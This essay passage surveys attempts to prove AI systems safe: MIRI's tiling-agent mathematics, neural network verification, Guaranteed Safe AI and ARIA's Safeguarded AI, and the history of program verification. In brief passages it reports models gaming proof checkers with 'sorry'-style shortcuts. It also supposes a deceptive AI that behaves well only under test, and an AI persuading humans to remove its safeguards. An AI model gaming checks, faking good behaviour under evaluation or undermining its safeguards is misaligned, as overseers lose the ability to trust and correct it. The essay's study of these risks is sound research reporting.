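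Agent A can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Adding an axiom to T that says everything T proves is true gives a stronger theory, T+1. An agent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, and an agent that uses T+2 can approve one that uses T+1. But if A starts with T+10, its successor can use at most T+9, and after ten rewrites the agent is back at T, with no weaker theory in the series for its next successor. Each generation can also prove slightly less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

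The problem does not arise if a checker that never changes verifies each proof before B acts. B can then search for proofs by any method. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. Yudkowsky similarly said in 2013 that he did not care what produced a proof, provided it was not a hostile superintelligence able to break out and destroy the rest of the system. The problem returns when the AI tries to replace the checker too.

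### Agents that trust their successors

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves a successor that is very similar to itself and has similar goals, and that successor can approve another, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. They showed that a chain of agents could avoid the obstacle by using some technical devices, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Their results applied to simple worlds without chance events, and they called their extension to uncertain worlds very crude.

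Fallenstein and Soares then proved that some agents of this type can tile if they can first prove certain convenient facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gave an example of a suitable environment, a diagram with a particular structure that shows which events influence which. Such facts are far easier to establish about a diagram than about a city.

Fallenstein and Soares also studied what happens when an agent trusts its successors too easily, a problem they called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. On Monday it proves that its later versions will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way on Tuesday and every day after, so the button is never pressed. A workable theory of self-trust has to let an agent approve a reasonable successor without letting it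 defer the task forever.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) dropped the requirement of complete proof. They described an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and revises it over time. For example, it can assign probabilities to the possible values of a distant digit of pi long before anyone has calculated it.

The algorithm works like a stock market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. If the market keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader can make money by repeatedly selling those shares, because about one digit in ten is a 7. The algorithm simulates a growing collection of such traders and sets each day's prices so that they cannot exploit the market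 for long. Its defining condition is roughly that no trading strategy a computer can carry out efficiently can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Many good properties follow from this one condition. The market's prices come to reflect patterns in mathematics before there is time to verify them, and they become accurate for statements about the prices themselves. For example, a price of 40 cents for the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" makes it true and a price of 60 cents makes it false, so neither price is right. Over time, the market's prices for such statements approach 50 cents, until no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 50 cents they will fall on.

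*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists the market's strong trust in its own reasoning among these properties. Roughly, if the market learns that it will later price a statement at 90 cents or more, it should price it at about that much now. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the trust is approximate and falls short of proof.

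Logical induction is probably the most impressive mathematics to come out of this programme, but nobody can use it to run a safe AI. Simulating its many traders takes far too much computing power. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so an AI that will eventually trust itself correctly may still get its first rewrite wrong.

### A sceptic's design

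Goertzel rejected the Scary Idea but also worked on how a self-improving AI might keep its goals. In his March 2010 blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem*, he suggested starting with theorems about systems in which part of the program structure stays fixed, then trying to relax that assumption. He wanted a "steadfast" system, one that over a long period either keeps pursuing its original goals or stops acting.

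Goertzel's *GOLEM* (2014) developed this into a full design. GOLEM is an outer structure that engineers could wrap around many different AGI systems. It searches for better versions of the system inside and uses a powerful but narrow AI to estimate how likely each version is to achieve the original goals. The best candidate replaces the current system, while the outer structure stays the same. For example, a delivery planner inside GOLEM could acquire an entirely new way of thinking, but the outer structure would still evaluate it against the planner's original goals.

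Goertzel offered "an informal but careful argument" that GOLEM may preserve its goals, but did not claim a proof. Because the outer structure never has to approve a replacement for itself, the design avoids the Löbian obstacle much as an unchanging proof checker does. But any mistake in that structure or in the original goals is permanent. An over-optimistic estimate could also lead GOLEM to adopt a version that later abandons the goals. Goertzel had acknowledged in 2010 that GOLEM would take too much computing power to run. In his 2024 work on metagoals, he was still looking for a "formally sound and practical approach".

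### What the proofs were for

In the 2013 article on mathematical proofs, Muehlhauser gave "provably" a more modest meaning than the slogan "provably friendly" AI suggested. He said MIRI staff tried to avoid that phrase because so many people took it to mean a complete guarantee.

His evidence came from cryptography. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system would require factoring a large number. People called such systems "provably secure", though nobody has ever proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that it would be much easier than factoring to trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, which Rabin's definition of security did not cover. Attackers have also worked out secrets by measuring how much power a computer uses. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007, a team published a digital signature scheme with a four-page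 security proof, and two years later other researchers broke the scheme because the proof contained an error.

A proof that an AI is friendly could fail in the same ways. Muehlhauser expected the specification to be even harder to write than in cryptography, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which he thought humans do badly. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that the theorems would mainly concern the AI's reasoning processes, not the outside world. Such a theorem might show that errors do not build up as the AI rewrites itself. Muehlhauser added that developers might only need to verify a top layer that controls the rest.

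His article still made a stronger claim about Friendly AI: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Nothing in the article supports "definitely". The cryptography examples show that proofs can fail and are useful when combined with testing, but they don't show that an unproved system must fail. Defending the stronger claim requires the argument about accumulating errors in self-modification, along with its assumptions about how AI will develop.

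Much of the work had a different purpose, which MIRI later called "deconfusion". The researchers thought that nobody understood what it would mean for a mind, even one with unlimited computing power, to reason well about itself. Soares compared this with chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly. Nobody could run that procedure, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon's readers knew what a chess program should approximate.

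By this standard, the programme had successes. Löb's theorem shows exactly where the simple version of "the AI will only make changes it can prove safe" fails, though the plan had sounded reasonable before the work on the theorem. Logical induction shows that a weaker form of self-trust is at least consistent. But the comparison with chess also shows the strategy's weakness, which is that getting from an ideal to a working machine can take a long time and many failures. Chess programmers had almost fifty years and could lose any number of games.

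### MIRI runs out of time

By its own account, MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", the theory of idealised agents, which includes most of this mathematics. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on new research directions that involved much more engineering. In late 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2024), it began to retreat from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2023 it began moving to public communication and the study of governance.

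MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time", and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI still supported some technical research but gave priority to policy and communication. According to MIRI, its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left that summer to continue as independent researchers.

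MIRI cited time as its reason and did not say that the mathematics had been a mistake. One employee, giving a personal opinion in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This is an insider's claim about intellectual influence, and it could be true even if the team produced no method that makes an actual AI safe.

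The work continues on a small scale. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to tiling, but for agents that weigh probabilities and outcomes instead of looking for proofs. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents reasoning this way would tile. In the 2025 paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify it, the first agent would not want to. The definition also fits a human deciding whether to trust an AI, or an AI that lets humans switch it off.

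In their proof, an agent that modifies itself forces its future self to make a certain choice. If it expects its future self to choose at least as well without being forced, it gains nothing from the modification. That expectation can be hard to justify, because an agent can have good reason to doubt itself.

One of their examples is an agent that chooses between a green and a red button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will choose red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore chooses red, though choosing green twice would earn more. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself, so the theorem has to exclude cases like this.

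Demski and colleagues first excluded them by assuming, in effect, that the agent's own decisions are good, which they called a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their improved theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides, but it still needs strong conditions. Each self-modification must change only one future choice and trigger no further modifications. The agent must also accurately estimate or overestimate the value of its best future choice without knowing what that choice will be. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Logical induction might help to remove this condition, but its early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for decisions. They said even the better theorems they hope to prove next would be "woefully unrealistic".

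The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience* examine what happens if the agent's estimate of its future choice is slightly wrong. The error does not grow as it passes through the proof. If the agent undervalues its future choice by one dollar, it may prefer a self-modification by at most one dollar. The agent would stop wanting such changes altogether only if, as it learned, the error shrank to zero for every modification it might consider. The notes do not show that this would happen.

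Some people sympathetic to the research doubt that it needs to solve the whole problem. One reader, commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's 2024 appeal for help with tiling research, preferred to assume a fixed top level in the learning algorithm and let the AI underneath become very powerful. The reader thought this might make it easier to prove or argue that the AI would end up with desirable properties, as GOLEM's outer structure was meant to do. But a fixed layer protects people only while the AI cannot or will not change it. Demski and colleagues warn that a highly intelligent AI might modify itself, or persuade humans to modify it, in ways that remove its safeguards.

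## How can anything be proved about a system that was trained?

The agents in MIRI's theorems were ideal reasoners that nobody had built. The AI systems people use today are neural networks, and no engineer wrote the rules they follow. But a trained network is a fixed calculation that multiplies and adds numbers in a known order, and people can prove things about it without understanding why it works. How much they can prove depends on the network's size and on whether anyone can state precisely what it should do.

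### A proof about two neurons

Suppose a tiny network corrects the steering of a model car. Its only input, x, is a sensor reading that should be 1.0 but may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. The network has two artificial neurons, h1 and h2, and one output, y, which is the steering correction:

- h1 = max(0, 2x − 1)
- h2 = max(0, x)
- y = h1 − h2

Here "max(0, ...)" means a neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Engineers call such a neuron a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

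The car's designers want to prove that y stays above −0.25 for every x from 0.9 to 1.1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, follows the range of possible values through the network. If x is between 0.9 and 1.1, then h1 is between 0.8 and 1.2, and h2 is between 0.9 and 1.1. The lowest y these ranges allow is the smallest h1 minus the largest h2, or 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3. Since −0.3 is below −0.25, the proof fails.

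The claim is still true. Both neurons stay positive over the whole range, so y is (2x − 1) − x, or x − 1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it doesn't account for both neurons having the same input x. Its worst case combines an output of 0.8 from the first neuron with 1.1 from the second, but the first occurs only when x is 0.9 and the second only when x is 1.1, so they can never occur together.

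The wider range is loose, but it is also sound. Soundness means that whatever a method asserts is true, even if it leaves much unsaid, and y really does stay between −0.3 and 0.3. The designers can tighten the result by splitting the input range at 1.0 and treating each half separately:

| x | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 0.1 |
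| 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 |

The value of y cannot fall below −0.2 in either half, which proves the claim. A stricter claim needs narrower pieces. To show that y stays above −0.11, the piece that starts at 0.9 must be narrower than 0.01. The claim that y stays above −0.05 is false, so no amount of splitting would prove it, but the verifier could try x = 0.9, get −0.1, and report a counterexample.

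Splitting one input takes little computation, but a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each one once produces 2^3072 pieces. Modern verifiers therefore carry formulas as well as ranges through the network. In the example, keeping h1 as 2x − 1 and h2 as x gives the exact answer, x − 1, without splitting.

This works perfectly only while each neuron's input stays on one side of zero. If the input can be anything from −1 to 2, the neuron's output is flat at first and then rises, and the verifier has to enclose this bend between straight lines. At an input of 0, the tightest upper line is at 2/3 while the true output is 0, so some looseness returns. The verifier can remove it by treating "neuron off" and "neuron on" as separate cases, but fifty neurons like this can require about a million billion cases.

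### How far the method reaches

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so this growth is not just a defect of particular tools. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Verifying a network is difficult because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the condition "a or b or not c", where each letter is 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If a network has one such neuron for every condition, and others to flag inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1, then some input triggers no failures or flags exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly.

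This describes the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how the best current tools perform. The competition has run every year since 2020, and each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and properties became larger and more complex each year.

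The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear formulas with case splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Participants propose the tasks and vote on which to include, so this figure does not describe networks in general. The largest network on the list has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a large language model can have a thousand times as many.

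Most of the properties are also modest. A typical one is that an image keeps its correct label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed six image classifiers that he had trained to make such proofs possible. One of them labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, the verifier could prove that the label stays correct when each colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, labels only 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label stays correct under those changes for 35.5 per cent. Across all six classifiers, the winning tool still exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per question on 2,994 of 60,000 questions.

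The competition also includes a language task, which uses a small sentence classifier. The task's designers rewrote each sentence in many ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, nor does it cover the system that turns sentences into numbers.

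Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the rules do not yet require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. As a result, "proved" often means that a large and complicated program reported success. The organisers describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

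### Proofs that depend on understanding

α,β-CROWN does not need to know how a network works. Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether that knowledge would make proofs shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what calculation a trained network performs.

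One can always prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible input. If the input is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, which a computer can handle. A language model that reads a page of text has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, so any proof has to cover many inputs at once.

Understanding how a network works can help researchers prove things about it. Suppose they find that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number that gets the most. They can compare the attention that numbers receive, pair by pair, and derive a guarantee for whole lists without running the network on them. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, measuring each proof's length and how close its guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding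 of the network, and more faithful understanding gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy.

They also found that a real network contains small irregularities that no simple explanation covers. Each one hardly matters, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push in the same harmful direction, much as interval arithmetic allowed for the worst case for h1 and h2. These errors add up and weaken the guarantee.

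Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned an operation from abstract algebra, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Their proof took 30 per cent of the time needed to try every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful guarantee. A researcher can easily believe a plausible but incomplete explanation of a network, and attempting a proof exposes the gaps. But 95 per cent accuracy is a weak safety guarantee, because it allows failures on one input in twenty, and those might be the inputs that matter most.

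The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, proposes giving up certainty. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, studies "heuristic arguments", which estimate a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two of its neurons are active together, and each is active on one input in a thousand. Without further information, the two might always be active together, so a proof can show only that the danger arises on at most one input in a thousand. A heuristic argument starts by assuming that the neurons are independent, which gives an estimate of one in a million. If a researcher then notices that both neurons respond to the same word, and that the second is active half the time when the first is,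 the estimate rises to one in two thousand.

A heuristic argument's estimate can keep changing as people notice more connections, whereas a correct proof stays correct. But a heuristic argument doesn't require assuming the worst about every small irregularity, so it might work on networks far too large for proof. It could also help with failures too rare to show up in testing. The danger is that an AI's worst behaviour may depend on a connection nobody has noticed.

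Early experiments gave mixed results. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often small language models produce very unlikely outputs. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than sampling many inputs, but worse than searching for inputs that make the rare output more likely, a method that requires much less theory.

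### Checking the plan instead of the mind

Another approach is to check the actions a network proposes rather than the network itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) grouped several proposals of this kind under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, three of the best-known scientists who warn about AI risk.

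Some formal safety researchers argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to sharing the road with them. A deceptive AI might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

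A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself, which may be a network that nobody understands. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, from which a computer can work out the effects of an action. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the AI or its output against the specification, and produces a certificate that other people can inspect.

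Driving is one of the paper's examples, and a case with invented numbers shows how the system would check a decision. A car is travelling at 8 metres per second, 20 metres behind a cyclist. The specification forbids the car to come within 3 metres of the cyclist. The world model puts the cyclist's speed between 2 and 6 metres per second but gives no probabilities within that range, so the verifier must check the whole range.

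1. The AI proposes to accelerate for two seconds, which would carry the car 24 metres. In the worst case the cyclist covers only 4 metres in that time, and the gap shrinks to 20 + 4 − 24 = 0. The verifier rejects the plan.
2. The AI proposes to hold its speed for two seconds. The car covers 16 metres, which leaves at least 8.
3. The verifier also checks that a simpler backup controller could take over at that point. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the backup needs 1.5 seconds to slow from 8 to 2 metres per second, and it gains 4.5 metres on the cyclist meanwhile. The gap never falls below 3.5 metres, so the verifier approves the plan and issues a certificate for the next two seconds.
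4. One second later the cyclist slows to 1 metre per second, which the world model had ruled out. A runtime monitor, a program that compares observations with the model's assumptions, notices this and switches to the backup. The gap is then at least 14 metres, and the car needs 8 to stop.

The world model in this example gives a range of speeds for the cyclist that is wide enough to include the true one. It is sound in the same way as the interval from −0.3 to 0.3. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates the idea with a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a prediction can be correct without being exact, but a wider range makes the verifier more cautious. If the range is wide enough, the verifier would reject every action except braking.

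The third step uses a design that the same article calls a "black-box simplex architecture". The verifier only has to show that, over a short period, the car stays in a position from which the backup can recover, not that the AI will drive safely forever. This is much easier to prove, but it requires a backup that is always available and safe. A car can use braking as its backup, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI that gives medical or political advice.

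Dalrymple and colleagues accept less than complete proof, and they grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each component has between six and eleven possible grades, and the table shows three of the grades for each.

| | Weak | Stronger | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
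| Specification | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Hand-written rules for a few hazards that are easy to define | A complete account of everything humans might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

For strong guarantees, they want a verifier that can at least stop after a finite time and state how much it has left unchecked.

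The guarantee can also account for doubts about the world model. If the model has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong at each step, a thousand-step plan that is provably safe in the model has at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe in reality. Somebody still has to justify the one-in-ten-thousand figure, and critics doubt that anyone can do this for open-ended tasks.

The paper compares its approach with trying to understand the network itself, and points out that the rules of chess are much simpler than the skill of a strong player. A model of the world may similarly be easier to write down than an account of how a capable AI decides what to do, though the paper acknowledges that this may vary by field.

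### Britain's programme changes course

The largest practical attempt at this approach is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA gives the budget as £59 million on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

The original plan had three technical areas. The first, which ARIA called "Scaffolding", would build a common language and platform for world models, specifications and certificates. It also included six teams from fields such as economics and law, who would study how to connect specifications with social values. The second, with £18 million, would adapt AI models to work with these tools. The third would apply the results to physical systems. Dalrymple hoped to show that AI could be useful while working through the kind of "gatekeeper"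 described above, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

In late 2025 he cancelled the second area shortly before applications closed, and the £18 million went to the tools instead. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have selected no team.

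ARIA also changed the third area, dropping a planned second round of physical applications and turning to cybersecurity. The first-round projects continued. ARIA said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and a gatekeeper cannot protect people from an AI that others run without one.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore focus on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. Work on energy grids, transport and medical devices might follow as the tools improved.

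Cybersecurity suits these methods unusually well. HACMS, an American military research programme, had already shown that formally verified software could withstand expert attackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the human effort such proofs require rises steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes AI can reduce it. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, from systems containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

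The results so far are mostly foundational. One team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is developing applications with industrial partners. In Ammann's plan, deployed systems with quantitative guarantees are still a goal.

The change of plan made sense given the evidence available, but it narrowed what the programme can show. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it wouldn't show whether a gatekeeper can control an AI that is smarter than the people who wrote the specification. Ammann also acknowledges that how much AI can help with this work depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. A human still has to notice a bad specification, because a proof checker only catches false proofs.

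### When AI writes the proofs

Proof has always required a lot of skilled labour. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that labour AI could take over. They use "vericoding" to mean giving a language model a formal specification and having it write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.

In one task, the model must write a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires that the result contain only zeros and ones and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs. The model writes the code and proof, and a proof checker accepts them or returns error messages. The model had five attempts on most tasks.

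Nine models tried thousands of tasks in three languages for verified programming:

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44.2% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many steps of a proof, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did badly in Lean partly because they had learned it mainly from mathematics. Verus is newer than Dafny, and its users must deal with practical details such as numbers that grow too large for the memory assigned to them.

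The models were those of 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. On an easier test, in which the program exists and only the proof is incomplete, the best success rate had already risen from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent for a single model about a year later. However, most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, far less than real software usually needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) combines the benchmark with a second one, in which a model must complete or repair proofs inside an existing code repository.

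Some models used commands that let them pass the checker without a complete proof. Lean's "sorry" makes the checker accept a missing proof, and Dafny has a similar command. The researchers blocked these shortcuts and stopped the models from altering the specifications. When they inspected a sample of successful answers, they found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. The checker accepted these answers because they met the specifications as written, and it cannot test whether a specification describes the intended task.

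AI systems have also produced proofs in mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues cite Seed-Prover, which, together with a geometry program, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a proof in Lean resolving a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Nat Sothanaphan, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, 2026). Lean checks every step of the proof, so readers don't have to trust either system.

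AI has also begun to write the verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 network competition. It settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it. Nobody has proved that Vibecheck's own code is correct, so the evidence for its reliability comes from testing.

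All this makes it much easier to prove things about code that an AI wrote, which is different from proving something about the AI. A program that adds binary numbers has a short specification, and a proof that the program satisfies it holds whether its author was careful, careless or hostile, so the proof is not evidence that the author is safe. A model that wrote a correct adding program could later delete somebody's files, and no one has a specification for "a trustworthy model" that a checker could apply to its billions of parameters.

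Verified code can still limit what an untrusted AI is able to do. Engineers might prove, for example, that the software around an AI agent lets it send messages only to approved addresses. If the proof and its assumptions about the hardware are correct, that limit holds however clever the agent is and whatever it wants. But the limit doesn't restrict what the agent writes, and the people who receive its messages might do what it asks.

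## Does a proof about a model protect anyone in the real world?

A proof that software will keep an AI within limits protects people only if the proof's assumptions are true of the actual computer and its surroundings. Computer scientists were arguing about this long before anyone proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, the plan to check an AI's actions against a world model and a safety specification. Critics of the plan now make many of the same objections, and experience has since tested some of them.

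### The dispute over program verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the best-known attack on program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Published mathematical proofs are sometimes wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem gradually, as they explain its proof to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do this for a program verification, which can fill dozens of pages even for a small program and contains no interesting ideas. They concluded that people could accept a verification only on blind faith.

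De Millo and colleagues also thought that faith in verification would make failures worse. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified software, made no special provision for errors that occur while a program runs, because they did not expect verified programs to have any. De Millo and colleagues compared this attitude to the belief that the *Titanic* could not sink.

The magazine that had published the article printed letters for and against it under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). In one, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared programmers who only test their work to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on diagrams. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport complained that the article had offered a false choice between sensible engineering without proofs and a completely unrealistic faith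 in verification, though he admitted that quite a few people had held that faith.

The prediction that verification would fail was wrong, because a computer can check a proof that no human would read. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof is about 200,000 lines long. Harvey Abramson, another of the 1979 letter-writers, had asked why anyone should believe a verifier that had verified itself. The usual answer is to keep the part that checks proofs small enough for experts to inspect, and to use it on many projects.

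Two later studies looked for bugs in software with such proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. They found more than 325 previously unknown errors in widely used compilers. They also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a verified core, and found no wrong translations by that core. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems and traced them to false assumptions about the unverified software and hardware around the verified parts.

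The proofs removed the errors they covered, and the remaining errors were concentrated at the boundaries of what had been proved. The seL4 proof originally assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct. Lawrence Paulson, who first developed the proof software used for seL4, thinks this is normal. He says somebody has to deal with every such assumption, though not necessarily by formal proof (Paulson, 2025, *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*). He also rejects the popular idea that verifiers learn nothing until they finish (Paulson, 2025, *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*).

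### Can anyone prove something about a machine?

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that logic can establish what an algorithm does, because an algorithm is an abstract procedure, but not what a program does when it runs on a machine and causes physical events. A chip may overheat or a wire may break, so only experience can show how the machine behaves. Better proof checkers cannot remove this problem. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

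Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about hardware. In a response printed with their letter, Fetzer said he was attacking a view held by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field. Hoare had written in 1969 that people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it.

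The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the matter in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), arguing that people on both sides sometimes confused a thing with a mathematical model of it. A theorem is about the model, but it also describes the machine to the extent that the model fits, as in any other applied mathematics. A reader then noticed that the quotation from Hoare omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that restoring them would not end the argument, because "environment" might mean a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

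On this account, Fetzer was right that no proof gives unconditional certainty about a machine, but wrong if he meant that such proofs are therefore worth little. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a counterexample to the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is true whatever happens, every program provably meets it, including one running on real hardware. This guarantee is certain but useless, and adding useful content to the specification means relying on more facts about the world.

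Barwise thought models of computers were good, since people build computers and understand them well. He was much less confident about models of everything around the computer. To predict whether a whole system will do its job, engineers may need to model what a user believes about the program, what she wants from it, and whether she can use a mouse quickly, a task he considered harder than modeling the solar system.

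### From the computer to the world

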